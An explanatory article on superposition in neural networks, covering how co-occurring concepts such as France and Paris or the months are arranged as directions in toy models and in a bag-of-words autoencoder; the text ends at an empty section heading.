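# Superposition and correlated features: how language models store related concepts such as countries and capitals

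## What it means for a model to store related concepts together

Superposition is when a neural network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that concepts have to share them. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that the same components of a language model handled both "France" and "Paris", and both "basketball" and "NBA". They guessed from this that the model stores concepts that often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, together in superposition. They also thought it unlikely that a linear method could separate the pairs.

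The phrase "stored together" has at least four meanings, and whether a language model stores related concepts together depends on which one is meant. Telling them apart takes some background on how a model represents a concept.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that compute long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of n numbers can be treated as an arrow in n-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations in terms of directions and angles.

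The residual stream is the list of numbers that matters most here. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token, and each layer adds its output, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer as "reading" from the stream by a linear projection and "writing" to it by adding a vector. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

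Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are blocks of neurons that transform the vector at a single token. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and each head works within a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The whole stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Even a large stream has little room for everything written to it, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1.

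### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about France". Most research in this area rests on an assumption that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, spelled out: every feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's value. In symbols,

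h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

where h is the activation, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is its value on this input, zero if the feature is inactive. A text about French cooking might contribute 1 times the France direction, 0.7 times a food direction and nothing along the basketball direction. Working out from the words that a text is about France may take many nonlinear steps. Only the map from feature values to the activation is linear.

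Language models represent many features as single directions, but some features don't fit this pattern. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found single directions for the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a place. It also lists studies of the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B in which the days of the week lie on a circle. The survey concludes that researchers can test the hypothesis only for a specific model, layer, feature and set of texts.

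### More directions than dimensions

If all the feature directions have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, the dot product of the activation with wᵢ is exactly xᵢ, so each feature can be read independently of the others. But n dimensions can hold only n orthogonal directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than n features by using directions that are almost orthogonal, and the number of those grows exponentially with n.

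*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) includes a proof that uses a short argument to show how fast the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows with dimension. The argument starts with m vectors whose n entries are each randomly set to +1/√n or −1/√n, so that every vector has length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is also an average of n random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−nμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair exceeds μ is below m²·exp(−nμ²/2). Whenever that number is less than 1, a set of m directions with all cosines within μ of zero must exist. For cosines up to 0.1 in size, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192.

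Real models seem to use nearly orthogonal directions, at least for their tokens. *Representational Capacity*, a 2026 paper, reports that most pairs of token embeddings in several models have cosines near zero, with a tail of higher values for related tokens. It also reports that "cat" and "dog" each appear to align partly with a common "animal" direction, which leaves only a modest similarity between the two.

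"Almost" orthogonal has a price. If the directions have length 1, the dot product of the activation with wᵢ now gives

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + (the sum, over all other features j, of xⱼ times wᵢ · wⱼ)

The sum in brackets is the interference. Every other active feature shifts the reading by its value times the cosine between its direction and the one being read. An inactive feature has value zero, so it shifts nothing. A feature is sparse if it is inactive on most inputs. Most concepts are sparse. Few texts mention basketball, for example, and fewer mention Martin Luther King. When few features are active at a time, the sum has few nonzero terms. A network can also clip the remaining interference by subtracting a small amount from every reading and setting negative results to zero.

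*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses three colours to show what happens when sparsity fails. It places red, green and blue in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, lands at the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, lands at the same point because the green and blue partly cancel the red. The two colours can't be told apart from the point alone. Limiting each colour to a mix of at most two of the three removes the ambiguity, but then salmon can't be represented.

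Ivanitskiy and colleagues give two limits on how many features with well-spread directions can be active at once before such mix-ups begin. If each feature switches on independently of the rest, the number can grow almost in proportion to n (as n divided by the logarithm of the number of features), and a network will still nearly always identify the active ones. A guarantee that covers every possible combination holds only up to a number of order √n. The difference matters for related concepts such as France and Paris, which do not switch on independently. Sparsity makes it rare for two unrelated features to be active together and interfere, but it offers much less protection to a pair that turns up in the same texts.

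### A worked example

Let France have the direction (1, 0) and Paris the direction (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. A text about Lyon activates France with value 1 and leaves Paris inactive, so the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with the Paris direction is 0.8. Anyone who takes this number as the value of Paris will wrongly conclude that the text is largely about Paris. Clipping low readings to zero is a poor remedy here, because a threshold of 0.9 would remove this false reading but also the correct reading from a text in which only Paris is active, with value 0.85.

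In a text about the Louvre, the France and Paris features are both active at value 1, so the activation is (1.8, 0.6) and the Paris reading is 1.8. The extra 0.8 is still interference, but it strengthens the reading of a feature that is present. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference and argue that networks can exploit it by arranging features according to which ones occur together. If nine in ten texts about France also mention Paris, an overlap that raises the Paris reading whenever France is active will help in nine of those texts and mislead in the other.

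Paris can still be read exactly despite the overlap. The vector (0, 5/3) has a dot product of 0 with the France direction and 1 with the Paris direction, so it returns 0 for the Lyon text and 1 for the Louvre text. Garg and colleagues conclude that the vector used to read a feature need not be the one that represents it, and that a clean reading requires only that the reading vector be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. However, the new vector is 1.67 times as long as the old one, so it can magnify interference from any third feature that overlaps with it. Two features in two dimensions are also an easy case, because once the other features' directions span the whole space, no nonzero vector can be orthogonal to all of them.

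A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a model's activations to predict a property of the input. In the simplest case, training finds one such reading vector. Safety researchers want to read single concepts, such as honesty, because behavioural tests alone don't show how a model reaches its decisions internally, as Bereska and Gavves argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Lee and colleagues stress that showing the model uses it requires a separate experiment, changing the representation and observing the output.

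### Correlated in the data, similar in direction

When people say that France and Paris are "correlated" in a model, they may mean that the two features tend to be active on the same inputs in the data, or that the feature directions in the weights have a high cosine similarity. Here "correlated" always refers to the data.

Correlation between concepts is measured by counting how often they appear together in texts. If 1,000 texts include 40 about France and 20 about Paris, and all 20 of the Paris texts are also about France, then a common measure of co-activation gives 20/√(40 × 20), or about 0.71. Similarity of direction can be computed without any texts once the directions are known. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) warns against confusing the two, because a high cosine means that two features write in similar directions but doesn't show whether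 they are ever active on the same tokens.

In principle, how similar two concepts' directions are and how often the concepts appear together can vary independently. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves this for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The result holds even when the rewriting is perfect. For example, a model could give "colour" and "color" almost the same direction although few texts use both spellings, and it could put France and Paris at right angles although they often appear together.

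*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 95,206 pairs of sparse-autoencoder features, pairs with a higher cosine had, on average, more similar descriptions. A language model wrote those descriptions, which capture what each feature seems to mean. This evidence about trained models is easy to over-read, because similarity of meaning is different from both cosine similarity and co-occurrence. For example, the two spellings of "colour" have the same meaning without co-occurring, while France and Paris co-occur although one is a country and the other a city.

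### Four senses of "stored together"

The strongest claim is that two features have *one shared direction*. If France and Paris both use the vector w, together they add (x_France + x_Paris) times w to the activation. No method, linear or nonlinear, can recover the two values from their sum. The model would then have a single "France-or-Paris" feature at that point in the network.

*Nearby directions* are a weaker form of storing concepts together. The cosine is well above zero but below 1, as in the example above, so reading one feature with a poorly chosen vector also picks up the other, though a better-chosen vector may still separate them. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier studies of language models in which related features cluster this way instead of spreading out as far as they can.

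A group of features can also occupy *a shared low-dimensional subspace* without all of its members being close to one another. For example, researchers have found the months of the year arranged in a circle. If the months were evenly spaced, January would have a cosine of 0.87 with February, 0 with April and −1 with July. A test for nearby directions would not group January with July, but both lie in the same plane, so a method that finds or erases that plane will find or erase both. Sharing a plane is informative only for three or more features, because any two directions lie in some plane. Such subspaces can carry information between layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes earlier layers writing features into small subspaces that later layers read from, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

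Finally, *one component may read and write both* features, as Chughtai and colleagues observed with France and Paris. Sharing a component doesn't by itself determine the angle between the features' directions. A head that works in 64 dimensions can read France along one direction and Paris along another at right angles to it, and write the two just as separately. Showing that their storage overlaps also requires measuring the directions.

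## Small networks trained on features that occur together

Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to check whether occurring together makes their directions closer or further apart. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data. They chose the features, decided which ones would occur together, and read the directions off the trained weights. Features that occurred together had directions at right angles when there was room and close together when there wasn't. If space was short and the features were also active often, their directions merged into one.

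### The network and its loss

The network squeezes n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original values. Its input x has one entry per feature. An m-by-n matrix W turns this into the activation h = Wx, and the output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so h is the same weighted sum of directions as before. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction. For a single feature, the output is

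x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + (the sum, over all other features j, of xⱼ times Wᵢ · Wⱼ) + bᵢ)

The sum in brackets is the interference, and bᵢ is a learned constant. A negative bᵢ removes small false readings. If the network gives a feature no direction, a positive bᵢ lets the network output the feature's average value.

Because the network uses one matrix both to represent features and to read them, it reads each feature with the same vector that represents it. It therefore can't use a different reading vector to separate overlapping features, as the worked example did with (0, 5/3) for Paris. Overlap causes more error here than it would in a network that learns its reading vectors separately.

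Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and all features. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. In the basic data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value, uniform between 0 and 1. The density, 1 − S, is the share of inputs on which a feature is active.

### Independent features

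Elhage and colleagues first trained networks on independent features to find out whether a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They gave a network two dimensions and five features of differing importance. With dense features, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing exactly opposite ways. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

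Antipodal pairs work because of the ReLU. Suppose features A and B have opposite directions of length 1, and only A is active, with value 0.7. The dot products are 0.7 for A and −0.7 for B, and the ReLU turns the second into 0, so both outputs are correct. The network makes an error only when A and B are active together. If A is 0.7 and B is 0.4, the activation has length 0.3 along A's direction, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Without a ReLU, negative interference causes as much error as positive interference, and representing more than m features never lowers the loss.

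Elhage and colleagues split the loss by how many features are active at once. If features are independent and very sparse, inputs with one active feature matter most, and on those inputs negative interference adds nothing to the loss. That reasoning fails for two features that always occur together, because neither is ever active alone.

### Generating features that occur together, or never do

A correlated set is a group of features that switch on and off together. A single random draw decides whether all the features in the set are zero. If they aren't, each gets an independent random value. Elhage and colleagues compare this to an image classifier with one set of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors).

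Features in an anticorrelated set are never active together. The whole set is zero with probability S, and otherwise one randomly chosen feature gets a value and the rest stay at zero.

Both kinds of set are extreme cases. Two members of a correlated set score exactly 1 on the co-activation measure that gave 0.71 for France and Paris in the earlier example, and two members of an anticorrelated set score 0. If France and Paris formed a correlated set, every text about Lyon would also mention Paris.

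A short calculation shows why co-occurrence should matter so much. Take two equally important features and a single dimension, with the bias at zero. Let each feature be active with probability p, and both together with probability q. The network has three simple options:

- It can represent one feature and drop the other. The dropped feature's squared value averages 1/3 when it is active, so the expected loss is p/3.
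- It can give them opposite directions. Errors then occur only when both are active. Each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, and the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average, so the expected loss is q/3.
- It can give them one shared direction. Both outputs then equal half the sum of the two values, and the expected loss is p/3 − q/4.

The table gives the loss for features that are independent (q = p²), always active together (q = p) or never active together (q = 0).

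| Arrangement in one dimension | Independent | Always together | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one feature, drop the other | p/3 | p/3 | p/3 |
| Opposite directions | p²/3 | p/3 | 0 |
| One shared direction | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 | p/3 |

Storing independent sparse features in opposite directions gives by far the lowest loss. At a density of 5%, the loss is a twentieth of that from dropping a feature. For features that always occur together, opposite directions are no better than dropping one. Two later papers make similar calculations for independent features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses features that are either 0 or 1, and finds a loss of 2p² for opposite directions and p for dropping one feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which the loss from placing a new feature opposite an existing one is proportional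 to the probability that both are active.

### Right angles when there is room

The first experiment with correlated features used two sets of two features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained several networks and found that they represented the two members of each set at right angles. Four directions can do this by forming a square, with each feature opposite a member of the other set. Errors then occur only when both sets are active at once. By the arithmetic above, the total loss is 2p²/3, compared with 2p/3 if the members of each set lay opposite each other. At a density of 5%, the loss is 20 times lower with the square arrangement.

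With two anticorrelated sets of two features, again in two dimensions, the networks instead placed the members of each set opposite each other. Since those members are never active together, this arrangement can reproduce all four features without error.

In these small networks, the features that share a dimension are those that do not occur together. Chughtai and colleagues guessed the reverse about France and Paris. If language models followed the same pattern as these networks, France and Paris would lie at right angles, and each would overlap with a concept from unrelated texts, such as basketball.

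The same thing happened in a larger network, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The ten directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. Ten perpendicular directions already fill a ten-dimensional space, so the directions in one set had to overlap with those in the other. Elhage and colleagues call such a set a "local almost-orthogonal basis". The network as a whole is in superposition, but inputs that activate only one set cause very little interference among the active features.

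If real networks were organised this way, researchers could study a narrow range of inputs, such as texts about France, with simple methods that normally fail under superposition. Elhage and colleagues think this would be useful but not enough for safety, because a claim that a model will never do something must hold for all inputs, including ones unlike its training data.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. Unlike the networks above, these had separate matrices for writing and reading, and they were trained to pick the right class rather than rebuild the input. When each input for one class always switched on together with an input for another, the classifiers also put the paired directions at right angles,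 while the angles between unpaired directions could vary.

Stevinson and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With independent inputs, the directions were at different angles each time. With paired inputs, the arrangements were more alike. When they placed the classes on a circle and made neighbouring classes tend to be active together, the arrangements were almost identical. Perturbed inputs designed to fool one network fooled another 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with paired inputs and 98% when the classes were on a circle. The pattern of co-occurrence therefore had a large effect on the geometry, even where it didn't fix every angle.

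### Side by side when space is short

In two dimensions, three pairs of correlated features can't each form a right angle and also stay well separated from the other pairs. The networks in this experiment arranged the six feature directions as a hexagon, with the two features in each pair next to each other. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form a hexagon like this.

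A numerical example helps explain why neighbours work best. The corners of the hexagon are numbered 1 to 6, every direction has length 1, and one set is active, with both its features at value 1.

If the two features are at corners 1 and 2, 60 degrees apart, each adds half its value to the other's reading, so both readings are 1.5. The readings at the other four corners are 0 or less, so the ReLU sets them to 0. Only the right two features remain, but their readings are too high. A bias of −0.5 would bring both back to 1.

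If the two features are at corners 1 and 3, each has a reading of only 0.5, while the absent feature between them, at corner 2, has the strongest reading, 1. If the two features are at corners 1 and 4, they cancel completely and every reading is 0.

The overlap between neighbouring features is constructive interference, because the two features always occur together. The network stores them in nearby directions only when placing them at right angles would work less well.

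### One direction for two features

In some of the six-feature runs, the two directions in a set merged. Elhage and colleagues attributed this to training that had not found the best solution. But when they varied the density, they found that merging can also be the best solution.

| Approximate density of the features | What the network did with the three pairs |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | Kept all six directions apart, in a hexagon |
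| 5% to 15% | Merged one pair |
| 15% to 20% | Merged two pairs |
| 25% to 50% | Merged all three pairs |
| 50% or more | Came closest to principal component analysis |

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data, keeps the directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. For two correlated features with values a and b, the first principal component is the normalised sum, (a + b)/√2, and the second is the normalised difference, (a − b)/√2. A network with room for only one of these performs best if it keeps the sum.

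How much it keeps can be worked out from the way the data were generated. When the features are active, with probability p, their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average of a² over all inputs is then p/3, the average of b² is the same, and the average of ab is p/4. The average square of the normalised sum is

(p/3 + p/3 + 2 × p/4)/2 = 7p/12

The total for the two features is 2p/3, or 8p/12. Storing their sum loses p/12, as shown in the earlier table, so it captures 7/8 of the total. Storing one feature and dropping the other captures only 1/2.

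The network stores both features in one shared direction, which is the strongest sense of "stored together", so it loses the difference between their values. If the values are 0.9 and 0.3, it outputs 0.6 for both, as it would if they were 0.3 and 0.9. The output still shows that both features are present, because in this data they always occur together. France and Paris do not always occur together, so a network that merged them would respond to a text about Lyon as if it were partly about Paris.

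The arithmetic also suggests why merging depends on density. Merging a pair adds an error of p/12, which grows in proportion to the density. Two different pairs interfere only when both are active, which happens with probability p², so doubling the density makes interference four times as frequent. At low densities, interference is rare enough that the network can keep the pairs unmerged, which preserves more information. At high densities, interference becomes the larger problem, and merging reduces it by leaving fewer directions that can interfere. Elhage and colleagues describe a tradeoff between PCA, which is favored as features become more correlated, and superposition, which is favored as they become sparser.

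Prieto and colleagues give another reason for this complete merging. Every principal component of this artificial data carries significant variance, so compressing the data by PCA places both members of each pair on the same point. They argue that ordinary text is different because a few components account for much of the variation in which words appear.

Two features can share a direction without being correlated. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two independent features in one dimension, leaving out the bias. He found that the best solution gives both features nearly the same direction when they are active often and both are important. The formulas above also show that a shared direction gives a lower loss than opposite directions once q is more than 4/7 of p. For independent features, this happens when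 each is active on more than 57% of inputs. Few concepts in text are that common, so correlation is a likelier cause of merging in a language model.

Merging can also be a temporary stage of training. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, it first learned a solution like PCA and then moved to a better one. The features often ended up at the corners of an octahedron, with each feature opposite a member of the other set and at right angles to the members of its own. They compare this with earlier work in which related items started with similar representations and split apart during training. A network that has merged two features might therefore separate them with more training, if it has enough capacity.

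### What carries over to language models

In these experiments, networks stored features that occur together at right angles, in nearby directions or in a single direction, depending on how much room there was and how often the features were active. Co-occurrence alone therefore doesn't make a network store two features together. To use these results in support of Chughtai and colleagues' guess, one would need to show that a language model is in one of the crowded cases. The number of features and dimensions isn't enough to show this, because the network with 20 features in ten dimensions was in superposition and still kept the correlated features apart.

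The setup also favours separation in ways that language modelling may not. The members of a correlated set have independent values, so the network cannot infer the exact value of one from another, and it is penalised for every error in either. A language model has to predict the next token, and for many texts that prediction may not depend on exactly how much of the content is about France and how much is about Paris. On the other hand, a language model can learn separate vectors for reading and writing, which makes nearby directions less harmful.

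Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition to carry over, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They are much less certain about the geometry, which includes all the results on correlated features, and they suspect that some of its neat shapes occur only in the toy model. They also say they are far from a comprehensive theory of what happens when features differ in importance or sparsity, or are correlated.

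Later theory has not fully closed that gap. *The Persian Rug* (2024), a mathematical analysis of a version of the same toy model, lists correlated data as a remaining question and suggests starting with data in which each feature is correlated with only a few others. Correlations between words in ordinary text are more complicated. "Paris", for example, sometimes appears with "France", but also sometimes with "fashion", "Olympics" or "Texas".

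## An autoencoder trained on which words occur together

In the artificial networks of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features had nearby directions only when space was short. In trained language models, related features often seem to be close together. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The features closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included features for other places in San Francisco.

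The circles of days and months mentioned earlier are more orderly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found both circles, in calendar order, in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse-autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components. Shapes this clear were rare among the 1,000 groups they scored from GPT-2, and they say it is unclear why.

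Some researchers objected that the superposition hypothesis doesn't explain geometry like this. Under that hypothesis, a feature's total overlap with other features matters, but which features it overlaps with shouldn't, so there is no reason for February to lie between January and March. If the arrangement of features carries information, a list of a model's features and the inputs that activate each one leaves out part of what the model has learned.

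Prieto and colleagues reply that the standard account leaves out correlation between features, which can make interference constructive. When a small network compresses lists of words from real texts, it places related words close together and arranges the months in a circle, even though its input has a separate feature for each word.

### Texts as lists of words

Prieto and colleagues call their setup Bag-of-Words Superposition. It uses WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After removing common words such as prepositions, they kept the 10,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary. They combined every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into one sample, a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that shows which vocabulary words appear at least once. They used about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation.

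This data has two advantages. The features are known in advance, as in artificial data, because each feature is the presence of one word. The correlations between features come from how people write, so nobody had to invent them.

The network is the ReLU autoencoder from the earlier experiments, but it now compresses 10,000 values into m numbers. Prieto and colleagues also studied a linear version without the ReLU for comparison.

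### When interference carries part of the signal

If Iᵢ stands for the interference on feature i, the network's output before the ReLU is

|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Iᵢ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal.

If features are sparse and nearly uncorrelated, Iᵢ is noise that the ReLU and a negative bias can remove. The network then performs best when |wᵢ|² is close to 1, so that the signal alone gives the right value.

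The linear version shows what changes when features are correlated. Its bias only corrects for the average of each feature, so it can be left out here. If eᵢ is the error, xᵢ minus the output, then rearranging the expression gives

Iᵢ = (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ − eᵢ

The best linear autoencoder performs PCA, keeping the first m principal components. If the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, has rank m or less, PCA discards nothing, so the error is zero. The interference is then exactly (1 − |wᵢ|²) times the feature's value, so it is zero when the feature is absent.

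Suppose, for example, that every text that mentions France also mentions either Paris or Lyon, but never both, and that neither city appears without France. The value for France is then always the sum of the values for the two cities, so the data for the three features fill only two dimensions. In the best linear solution with m = 2, each feature's direction has a squared length of 2/3. France lies between the two cities, 60 degrees from each, and the cities are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of France with either city is 1/3, and that of Paris with Lyon is −1/3.

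A text that mentions France and Paris then gives these readings:

| Word | Signal | Interference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2/3 | 1/3 from Paris | 1 |
| Paris | 2/3 | 1/3 from France | 1 |
| Lyon | 0 | 1/3 from France, −1/3 from Paris | 0 |

All three outputs are correct without a ReLU. France and Paris each get a third of their output from the other, and the interference on Lyon cancels.

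The method relies on texts following the pattern. If a text mentions France but neither city, the autoencoder outputs 2/3 for France and 1/3 for each city. Real text often breaks such patterns, so its covariance is only approximately low-rank. Prieto and colleagues therefore expect networks to combine the two methods, arranging directions so that much of the interference helps and using the ReLU and a negative bias to remove false readings.

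### Why weight decay favours shared directions

Weight decay is a common training method that penalises large weights. In this network, the penalty depends on the sum of the squared lengths of all feature directions.

Filtering out interference requires a squared length of about 1 for every feature the network represents, so the squared lengths of n features add up to about n. The best linear solution is a projection onto m dimensions, where the squared lengths always add up to m, however many features there are. In the example above, the linear solution's total is 2 instead of 3. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, it would be 1,000 instead of as much as 10,000.

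The solution with smaller weights is accurate only if a few patterns account for most of the variation in the data. When they do, weight decay and a small m both push the network towards nearby directions for words that occur together. This can happen even if having related words near each other has no direct benefit. Many language models are trained with weight decay, so it may have the same effect on them, although their training task is different.

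### Linear and non-linear superposition

Two features can overlap and still be easy to separate, so Prieto and colleagues define superposition by both geometry and recovery. They measure recovery with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the feature)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Features are in superposition if each one overlaps with at least one other and some decoder can recover them all to within a chosen tolerance. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover it, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can.

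Two independent features that point in opposite directions in one dimension, as in the earlier table, are an example of the non-linear kind. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the R² for features that are either 0 or 1. With a ReLU, R² approaches 1 as the features become sparser, and is about 0.95 at a density of 5%. With the best linear decoder, R² is exactly 0.5 at any density. A poor result from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

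Under these definitions, one part of Chughtai and colleagues' guess about France and Paris can be true while the other is false. If the concepts are in linear superposition, the model stores them in superposition, but a linear method can still separate them, as in the example with France, Paris and Lyon.

### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues first tested the idea on 12 artificial features arranged in a circle, like the months. For each sample, they picked a point on the circle and switched features on at random, favouring those near that point. As a result, neighbouring features were often active together, while features on opposite sides rarely were.

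The linear autoencoder always learned the first m principal components, which reflect the circular pattern. The ReLU autoencoder did the same when m was below 6. From m = 6 to m = 10, it arranged features in antipodal pairs instead. At m = 12, every feature had its own dimension and the circular pattern had disappeared.

The switch happens at six dimensions because the 12 features make six pairs, and each pair can then have its own dimension. As calculated earlier, an antipodal pair causes errors only when both features are active, so the best partners are features that rarely occur together, such as January and July. With fewer than six dimensions, there isn't room for all six pairs, and the network uses the shared pattern instead.

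Prieto and colleagues repeated the test with features arranged in a figure of eight and on a sphere. The linear and ReLU networks again had similar geometry at small m and different geometry at larger m.

### Clusters of related words

With real text and m = 200, words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science words divided into smaller clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. At m = 800 the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay restored them, as expected from the argument about weight norms.

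The evidence for these clusters comes from plots made with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours close together. Clusters also appeared in plots made with two other methods.

Words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still formed clusters by meaning. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the network projects such words onto directions they share with related words, without giving them enough capacity to be told apart. A rare French town, for example, might land near France and Paris even though the network could hardly tell whether a text mentioned that town or another one. A concept's position near related concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model can recover it.

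### December, Christmas and the Beatles

In WikiText, January appears more often with December and February than with August. Principal component analysis of the 12 month words in the data arranges them in a circle, even without a network. With m = 1,000, the directions that the ReLU autoencoder learned for the months form the same circle.

The autoencoder represents seasonal words with vectors similar in direction to those of the months they occur with. When December and Christmas appear in the same sample, December adds to the output for Christmas. If all 12 months appear, their contributions nearly cancel, so they don't produce a false output for Christmas.

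The other words in a sample matter because the network reconstructs "Christmas" poorly from that word alone. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its output is 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas", the other words bring its output closer to 1.

The result for "Beatles" is similar. The network reconstructs the word and the surnames of the band's members with an R² close to zero when each appears alone, but above 0.5 in real samples. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the samples containing it. When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias usually keep the output for "Beatles" at zero. Relying on context makes reconstruction worse in unusual texts. For example, a network that used "France" to help reconstruct "Paris" would underestimate "Paris" in an article about Paris, Texas.

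Prieto and colleagues tested whether the months were in linear superposition by training a linear decoder to recover them. The decoder reached an R² of 0.98, even though no two months had orthogonal directions. A linear method could therefore separate 12 features that overlap and occur together.

The high score also shows that the circle is only part of the geometry. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, and two numbers aren't enough for a linear decoder to recover 12 words that vary separately. The months share a low-dimensional pattern, which is one of the senses of "stored together", but they must also differ from each other in directions outside that plane.

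### How common each kind is

Prieto and colleagues also sorted the words of a network with m = 800, using an R² threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words were in neither group, presumably because the network reconstructed them too poorly.

The threshold for these counts is loose, since an R² of 0.5 leaves half of a word's variance unexplained. The definition of linear superposition also doesn't require interference to help. A frequent word with a dimension almost to itself would qualify if it overlapped slightly with another word, so 522 isn't the number of words that benefit from interference. "Beatles" benefits a great deal, and it also depends on the ReLU.

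Word frequency affects how long a shared pattern lasts as the network grows. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer. In small networks, both groups were arranged in order. As m increased, the months became nearly orthogonal first, while the numerals were still in order. If language models behave the same way, a common pair such as France and Paris might have well-separated directions in a model where rarer countries and capitals still overlap.

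### Geometry without co-occurrence

Some meaningful shapes come from something other than words occurring together. Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether the current word is "cat", and doubling it gives a stronger signal for the same property. A *value-coding* feature is a number that a linear regression can recover, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. Doubling it changes what it represents, so a doubled latitude refers to a different place.

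A small network trained on the 1,000 most populous US cities illustrates how value-coding creates geometry. Given two cities, the network had to predict which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated. A linear probe trained on some of the city vectors then predicted the coordinates of other cities with an R² of 0.98. The network had learned where the cities were because their coordinates are useful for the task.

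An ablation, which removes part of a representation to see what depends on it, confirmed this. Prieto and colleagues did the same with a network that adds numbers modulo 113, where the useful values are sines and cosines.

| What remained of the representation | Accuracy on compass directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding part | 93.2% | 94.0% |
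| Everything except the value-coding part | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding part took up less than a tenth of the dimensions, yet the networks could do little without it.

Paris and Versailles could have similar directions in a language model because texts mention them together or because the model represents where they are. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape formed by a group of features matches how those features occur together, but they leave open how to separate the two causes in a large model.

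### From lists of words to language models

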